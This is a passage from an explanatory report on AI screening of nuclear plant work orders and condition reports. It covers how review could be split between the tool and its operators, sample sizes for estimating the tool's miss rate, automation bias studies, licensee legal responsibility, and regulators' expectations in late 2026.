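The study takes the opposite view of B-28, which comes just before risk screening. The Maintenance Rule also requires plants to track how many hours important equipment is unavailable and to take additional measures if the hours exceed a set limit. In B-28, engineers look up the equipment in the plant's Maintenance Rule database and decide whether the job would use too many hours. They answer "yes" for about 75 work orders a year, and the check costs $45,000.

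Al Rashdan and colleagues propose a database comparison and an estimate of the time lost, based on past work orders. Suppose a pump can be unavailable for at most 200 hours and has already been unavailable for 150. A planner allows 40 hours for the next job, which would bring the total to 190. But if similar jobs have taken 60 hours on average, the likely total is 210, so the planner should look for another week or a way to shorten the job.

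This is easier to automate than B-31 because the question is narrow and the answer can be checked later. After the job, engineers can use the recorded time the pump was out to measure the tool's error and correct it. As with other equipment lookups, a person still has to confirm that the job will disable the pump.

The estimate would also be useful in the risk calculation, though the study doesn't propose this. The added probability is proportional to the hours, so a job that takes 50% longer than planned adds 50% more risk. An average isn't enough here. If four similar jobs took 40 hours and a fifth took 140, the average is 60 hours, but none of the jobs took close to 60. With train A out at our invented plant, a 40-hour job adds 8×10⁻⁷ and needs only normal work controls, while a 140-hour job adds 2.9×10⁻⁶. The tool should also show the engineer the long job, so that the plant can prepare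 precautions before the repair starts to overrun.

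## Human review, legal responsibility and regulators' expectations

The assurance that an engineer makes the final decision applies only to jobs that reach one. In the workflow that Al Rashdan and colleagues propose, software answers a screening question, and if the answer is "no", that check ends. If the software wrongly clears the air dryer job from the coolant example, no operator considers the letdown valves.

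Other people see the job later, but they don't repeat the check. The ten or so staff at the certification meeting have two hours to cover a week with around 72 online jobs, or about 100 seconds per job. The crew and operations staff may notice the problem on the day of the work, though they have no particular reason to look for it.

### Four ways to arrange the review

Take the hypothetical coolant tool with the error rates of the best Idaho classifier. In a year of 3,750 checks, it flags about 275 orders and clears 3,475, of which 26 really affect the coolant. A plant could divide the work between the tool and its operators in four ways:

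| What operators read | Orders a year | Missed cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Every order, with the tool's advice | 3,750 | 26 |
| Only the flagged orders | 275 | 0 |
| Flagged orders and the tenth of cleared orders with the least certain scores | About 620 | 13, if half of the misses have uncertain scores |
| Flagged orders and a random 5% of cleared orders | About 450 | 1 or 2 |

Reading only the flagged work orders saves the most time, but it gives operators no chance to catch the ones the tool misses. Operators may also misjudge the tool, because the only errors they see are false alarms. After a year of those, they might ask for a higher threshold, which would increase the number of misses.

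Adding the uncertain cases is an efficient way to catch misses if the tool's uncertainty roughly matches where it is weak. But it won't catch the air dryer job, because a classifier trained without an example of an air dryer affecting the coolant may give the order a very low score and treat it as an easy "no". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) discusses a different signal, how far a new case lies from the training data. That would catch an unusual order, but the air dryer job may not look unusual, since plants change air filters all the time.

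A random sample catches few misses, but it includes confident mistakes in proportion to how common they are, so reviewers can use it to estimate how often the tool's "no" answers are wrong. A plant could also review the uncertain cases and still read only about a fifth of the orders.

Reading every work order takes operators less time than researching the ones that look suspicious. If they still research those orders after the tool has cleared them, the plant saves almost nothing but gains a second opinion. Because the check costs only $37,500 a year, that may be better than skipping the research to save money.

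### How many cleared orders a plant has to check

Suppose operators check *n* randomly chosen orders that the tool cleared and find no misses. If a share *p* of all cleared orders are misses, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.1%, the plant needs a sample so large that a miss rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result at most 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

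A useful approximation is 3 ÷ p. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the tool would still clear three or four jobs that affect the coolant each year, compared with 26 in the example.

A 5% sample covers about 174 cleared orders a year, so reaching 3,000 would take 17 years. If operators find one miss, the plant needs about 4,740 orders for the same confidence. The calculation also assumes that operators recognise every miss they read. If they recognise only 80%, a clean sample must contain about 3,750 orders. The count restarts whenever the vendor updates the model, unless the plant can show that the new version is at least as good.

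A plant needs a smaller sample if its claim covers only one year's 3,475 cleared orders and not the tool in general. A clean sample of about 1,830 is enough because it covers more than half of those orders, though this is still far more than 5%.

Small samples are much better at exposing a bad tool than at confirming a good one. With 26 misses among the cleared orders, the 5% sample has a 74% chance of including at least one. With three misses, the chance falls to 14%.

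It is therefore easiest to collect the evidence before anyone relies on the tool. If the tool runs alongside the operators for a year, as EPRI's guide recommends for condition reports, they will check all 3,475 orders it clears anyway. A plant that skips this step to save time may spend the next decade collecting the evidence it missed. Pooling results from several plants would be faster, but accuracy varies so much between utilities that a clean record at one plant is only limited evidence that the tool will be accurate at another.

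### Reviewers who trust the tool too much

All of this assumes that operators judge each order on its merits, which people who work with a computer aid often fail to do. They may overlook a problem because the aid didn't mention it, or follow a recommendation that contradicts the evidence in front of them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had an aid that usually told them when a gauge needed attention. When the aid failed to alert them, they responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Both groups could see the same reliable gauges. An operator reading an order that the tool has cleared is in a similar position, although with much more training and more at stake.

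Experts are susceptible too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of images that the radiologists rated correctly:

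| Experience | Suggested rating correct | Suggested rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. If operators reading every order caught the coolant tool's misses at that group's rate, they would find 12 of the 26 and sign the other 14, allowing the work to go ahead. Operators could do better than this because the coolant question has a yes-or-no answer, which is easier than a rating scale. They could also do worse, because only one in 134 of the tool's "no" answers would be wrong, compared with nearly a third of the later suggestions in the experiment, and people find it hard to stay alert for errors that rare.

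Walker and colleagues ran a survey on nuclear maintenance at a 2023 conference on plant instrumentation. They showed participants an app that diagnoses pump problems and asked whether they would trust it. Participants said they would probably be comfortable acting on the app's recommendation if it supplied enough information, even if they didn't understand the algorithm. The survey measured willingness to rely on a tool, not the ability to notice when it is wrong. Walker and colleagues proposed comparing the maintenance decisions people make with and without the model's recommendation.

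Explanations do not necessarily help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* with crowd workers who judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. A well-written explanation of why the air dryer can't affect the coolant could have the same effect on a tired operator.

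Confidence scores did slightly better in a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. People followed the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. But their decisions didn't become more accurate overall, partly because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same cases.

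Having people think first seems more promising. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of doing this, including asking for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion. People who used these designs to choose healthier ingredients for meals relied less on wrong suggestions than people who simply saw an explanation, but they also liked the designs less. This supports hiding a screening tool's answer until the operator has recorded their own. This removes the time saving, so a plant would probably reserve it for orders on safety equipment and for the random sample.

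Plants can also test their reviewers directly. Airport security software tests screeners by occasionally inserting the image of a weapon into an X-ray of an ordinary bag. A plant could put copies of old work orders with known effects into the review queue, mark them as cleared by the tool, and count how many the operators catch. The plant would need a safeguard to keep the copies out of the real schedule.

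### Who answers for a wrong "no"

Under US rules, the plant owner that holds the operating licence is responsible for a job the software wrongly cleared. Appendix B of the NRC's reactor regulations (10 CFR Part 50) lets the owner delegate quality work to contractors, but the owner remains responsible for it. It also requires the owner to promptly identify and correct conditions adverse to quality. If a classifier labels such a condition harmless and nobody corrects it, the owner has failed to meet that requirement, even if the software is accurate on average.

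A contract might oblige the software vendor to pay the owner for damage, but it can't transfer the duties under the licence. 10 CFR Part 21 requires suppliers of safety-related components and services to report serious defects. A plant that buys screening software as an ordinary business tool generally doesn't have that protection, so it may learn about a defect found at another plant only if the vendor chooses to disclose it.

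When staff report a problem with safety equipment, a senior reactor operator on shift, who holds an individual NRC licence, is personally responsible for deciding whether the equipment is still operable. Software can supply information for that decision but can't hold the licence. The NRC inspection procedure *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) treats it as a weakness if problems that affect operability don't reach the control room promptly. A tool that selects which reports the control room sees is therefore much riskier for the owner than one that selects reports for a committee to see afterwards.

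The tool should also give the responsible operator the equipment tag, the rule it applied and the passage it relied on, which the operator can confirm in a minute or two. If it returns only "no effect on reactor coolant", the operator has to trust it or redo the check. The plant should save the same details with the model version and the reviewer's name. Without that record, it will struggle after an event to find out whether the software, the equipment list or the reviewer was at fault, and which other jobs had the same problem.

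The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes an international project whose participants saw benefits in giving regulators real-time plant data but worried that this might shift legal responsibility or change what people expect of the regulator. If NRC staff could see a tool's output as it cleared a job, the public might reasonably ask why the staff didn't object.

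The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, issued in July 2026, would also change the quality rules. It would add an Appendix T as a voluntary alternative to Appendix B for applicants that meet certain conditions. Quality requirements would depend more explicitly on how much each piece of equipment matters to safety. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the NRC would also give up oversight of suppliers where appropriate. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told POWER, in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, that the agency hoped to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The proposal doesn't specifically address screening software, but if owners came to rely on lighter checks of their suppliers, their own testing of the software would matter more.

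### What regulators ask for

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the NRC set out a shared view in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, so it contains nothing a plant must comply with. It is still the clearest indication of what the three regulators would ask about.

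They sort uses of AI by how serious a failure could be and how much the AI does on its own. Where a failure could significantly affect safety but people have time to check the output before anyone acts on it, they call for "a robust verification process". Their examples include systems that help maintain safety equipment. Where there isn't time to check, the AI has to work properly, or a more reliable system has to limit the damage if it doesn't.

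Safety screening usually belongs in the first of these groups, because plants schedule most jobs weeks ahead and someone has time to check the tool's answers. But if a "no" from the tool goes straight into the schedule unchecked, the tool is acting on its own, even though there was time for review. The exception is emergent work, such as an urgent pump repair, where there may be only an hour or two for checking.

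The regulators also warn that people may stop monitoring a system because it usually works, leaving them "no longer an effective backup". They also warn that using the same AI at several reactors could cause the same failure at all of them. If half of the US fleet used one screening product, a gap in its coverage of instrument air could let similar jobs through at dozens of plants, and those plants wouldn't find the gap by comparing their results.

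Equipment with no safety function can still affect safety. In the paper's example, an AI system analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends cutting some of the work. Turbine trips become more frequent, each one trips the reactor, and the reactor's protection systems have to operate more often than they should. A plant that automated screening only for "non-safety" equipment could have the same problem.

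The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC favour the simplest technology that can do a job, and suggest using conventional software to limit what the AI can do. For screening, this supports using exact lookups for trains and dates. It also suggests letting the AI add flags but never remove one raised by a lookup or a person. The AI's mistakes could then waste time, but couldn't prevent a review that would otherwise have happened.

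They note that no method exists for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail. This is less of a problem for screening than for uses such as reactor control. A screening tool gives thousands of similar answers a year, and people can check them one by one, so a plant can at least estimate how often the tool is wrong.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, gives more practical advice in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, though this isn't binding either. It distinguishes systems in which people take part in each decision ("in the loop"), supervise without making the decisions ("on the loop") or play little or no part ("out of the loop"). If operators see only flagged orders, they are in the loop for 275 of the 3,750 orders (7%) and out of it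 for the other 3,475, so it would be inaccurate to describe the whole arrangement as "human in the loop".

The IAEA points out that a reviewer who accepts every recommendation won't catch the AI's errors. It therefore recommends evaluating the person and the AI together. A plant can't tell from the tool's recall alone how many misses will get through, because that also depends on how many the operators catch.

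The IAEA describes a gradual route to more automation, much like EPRI's. The plant should document the plan, set measures for moving to each stage, and reduce the AI's autonomy if its performance gets worse. British regulators, who tried out two AI applications on paper in a "regulatory sandbox", also recommended gradual deployment, along with attention to the limits of the training data. Neither publication sets a numerical limit on errors, so each plant would have to justify its own.

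### The NRC in late 2026

The NRC has no regulation written for AI screening tools. A review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, published in October 2024, found the framework "generally sufficient" for AI but identified areas that might need clarification. The NRC still gave this as its position in November 2026. (Its web pages now call AI "super intelligence", following an executive order of 29 September, as the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page explains.)

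Nuclear Engineering International reports that Southwest Research Institute, which carried out the review, used the guides because they often go into more detail than the regulations. The institute found potential gaps in 71 of them. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists the categories of gaps, which include "implied manual actions", periodic testing, and software for critical applications. Implied manual actions are the most relevant to screening. If a guide tells staff to review something, it was probably written on the assumption that a person would do it, and a plant could argue either way about whether software is allowed to.

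The working group considered nine ways to fill such gaps. It was least keen on issuing a new regulation, revising the guides one at a time, relying on standards from professional societies, and leaving everything as it is. It preferred a set of lighter options, including a desk guide that might suit inspectors. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, both the applicant and the NRC find it hard to tell whether an application is complete.

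The NRC's plans were changing again in September, when officials said it would publish a reformulated AI strategy within months, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Much of what they described concerns the NRC's own use of AI, for example to save inspectors administrative work. On AI at the plants, chief AI officer Caroline Carusone said the NRC needs to understand what a system does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. A plant could answer those questions with a year of parallel results and a count of misses, but not with a vendor's accuracy figure alone.

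The NRC is also working with French and German organisations to develop a method for using language software in nuclear oversight. The US part covers classifying event reports and keeps experts involved in the judgement. If the NRC publishes error rates for this classification, plants will have a useful benchmark from their own regulator.

### What inspectors would see

An NRC inspector could discover a plant's screening errors while checking how well it finds and fixes problems. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023) governed that work from January 2024. The agency made the team inspection less frequent in May 2026 and shorter in September:

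| | From January 2024 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team inspection | Every two years, 212 to 288 hours | Every three years, 64 to 81 hours |
| Follow-up of selected issues | 4 to 8 a year, 61 to 81 hours at a site with one reactor | 7 to 9 a year, 90 to 110 hours per site |
| Average hours a year for both | About 196 | About 124 |

The extra time for selected issues replaces less than a third of the time lost from team inspections. A classifier that consistently underrates one kind of problem leaves a pattern across dozens of minor reports. A team looking at the whole programme has a fair chance of noticing that pattern, but a follow-up is less likely to reveal it because it begins with an issue that somebody has already picked out.

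Inspectors still review trends twice a year, and they spend 10 to 15% of most other inspections checking whether the plant has found, recorded and classified problems properly. They also choose what to look at by risk, so they are much more likely to read about a safety pump than if they chose at random. But the reduced team inspection no longer has to cover the plant's own audits and self-assessments, although inspectors may choose these as one of the selected issues. At a plant with automated screening, those audits would probably contain the best evidence about the tool.

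The September 2026 procedure doesn't mention AI. In one respect it doesn't need to, because it directs inspectors to concentrate on results. A wrong significance rating on a significant condition counts against the plant whether a committee or a classifier assigned it. But nothing in the procedure prompts inspectors to ask about the tool's threshold, its last update or the results of sampling. They could find one wrongly rated report, see the plant correct it, and never learn that the software had made the same error on 40 others. An inexpensive desk guide with five or six questions would fix that.

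### Does every report need a committee?

Supporters of automatic screening have a good case against the present system. The five or so people at the daily screening meeting have about 72 seconds for each condition report. At 6,000 reports a year, the meetings take about 600 staff-hours and cost $120,000, much of it spent on trivial problems such as dripping taps and failed lights. Nobody can think hard about a subtle problem in 72 seconds, and a committee that has just agreed on 20 trivial reports may approve an important one without enough scrutiny. Carusone similarly argues that AI can let the NRC's own experts spend more of their time using their expertise.

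Committees also make inconsistent decisions, and software could reduce that inconsistency. If the software sends doubtful reports to people and the plant checks a sample of the rest, the plant may well find more real problems than it does now.

The opposing argument comes from licensing, a different part of the industry. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf criticise using AI to prepare licensing documents faster. They argue that preparing the documents is itself safety work, because engineers discover gaps in their reasoning when they have to explain why a design is safe. A model that produces the finished text lets them skip that step, so the document may look the same even though nobody has done the thinking it is supposed to record.

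Guerra and Khlaaf are not writing about maintenance, and their argument applies to only some of it. An operator learns little about reactor safety from classifying a work order for a canteen tap, but one who spends half an hour tracing the air supply to the letdown valves may remember it when the air pressure drops. Committee meetings can have a similar benefit. When a maintenance coordinator mentions a noisy fan, an engineer may recall a temperature alarm in the same room. A classifier that reads reports one at a time would not rate either as serious.

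The published accuracy studies don't show how often the committee's discussion changes a classification, because they record only the final label. A plant could track this for a few months, along with what prompted each change. If nearly all the changes involve safety equipment or a link between two reports, the committee can stop reading reports about minor items such as taps and spend several minutes on each remaining report.
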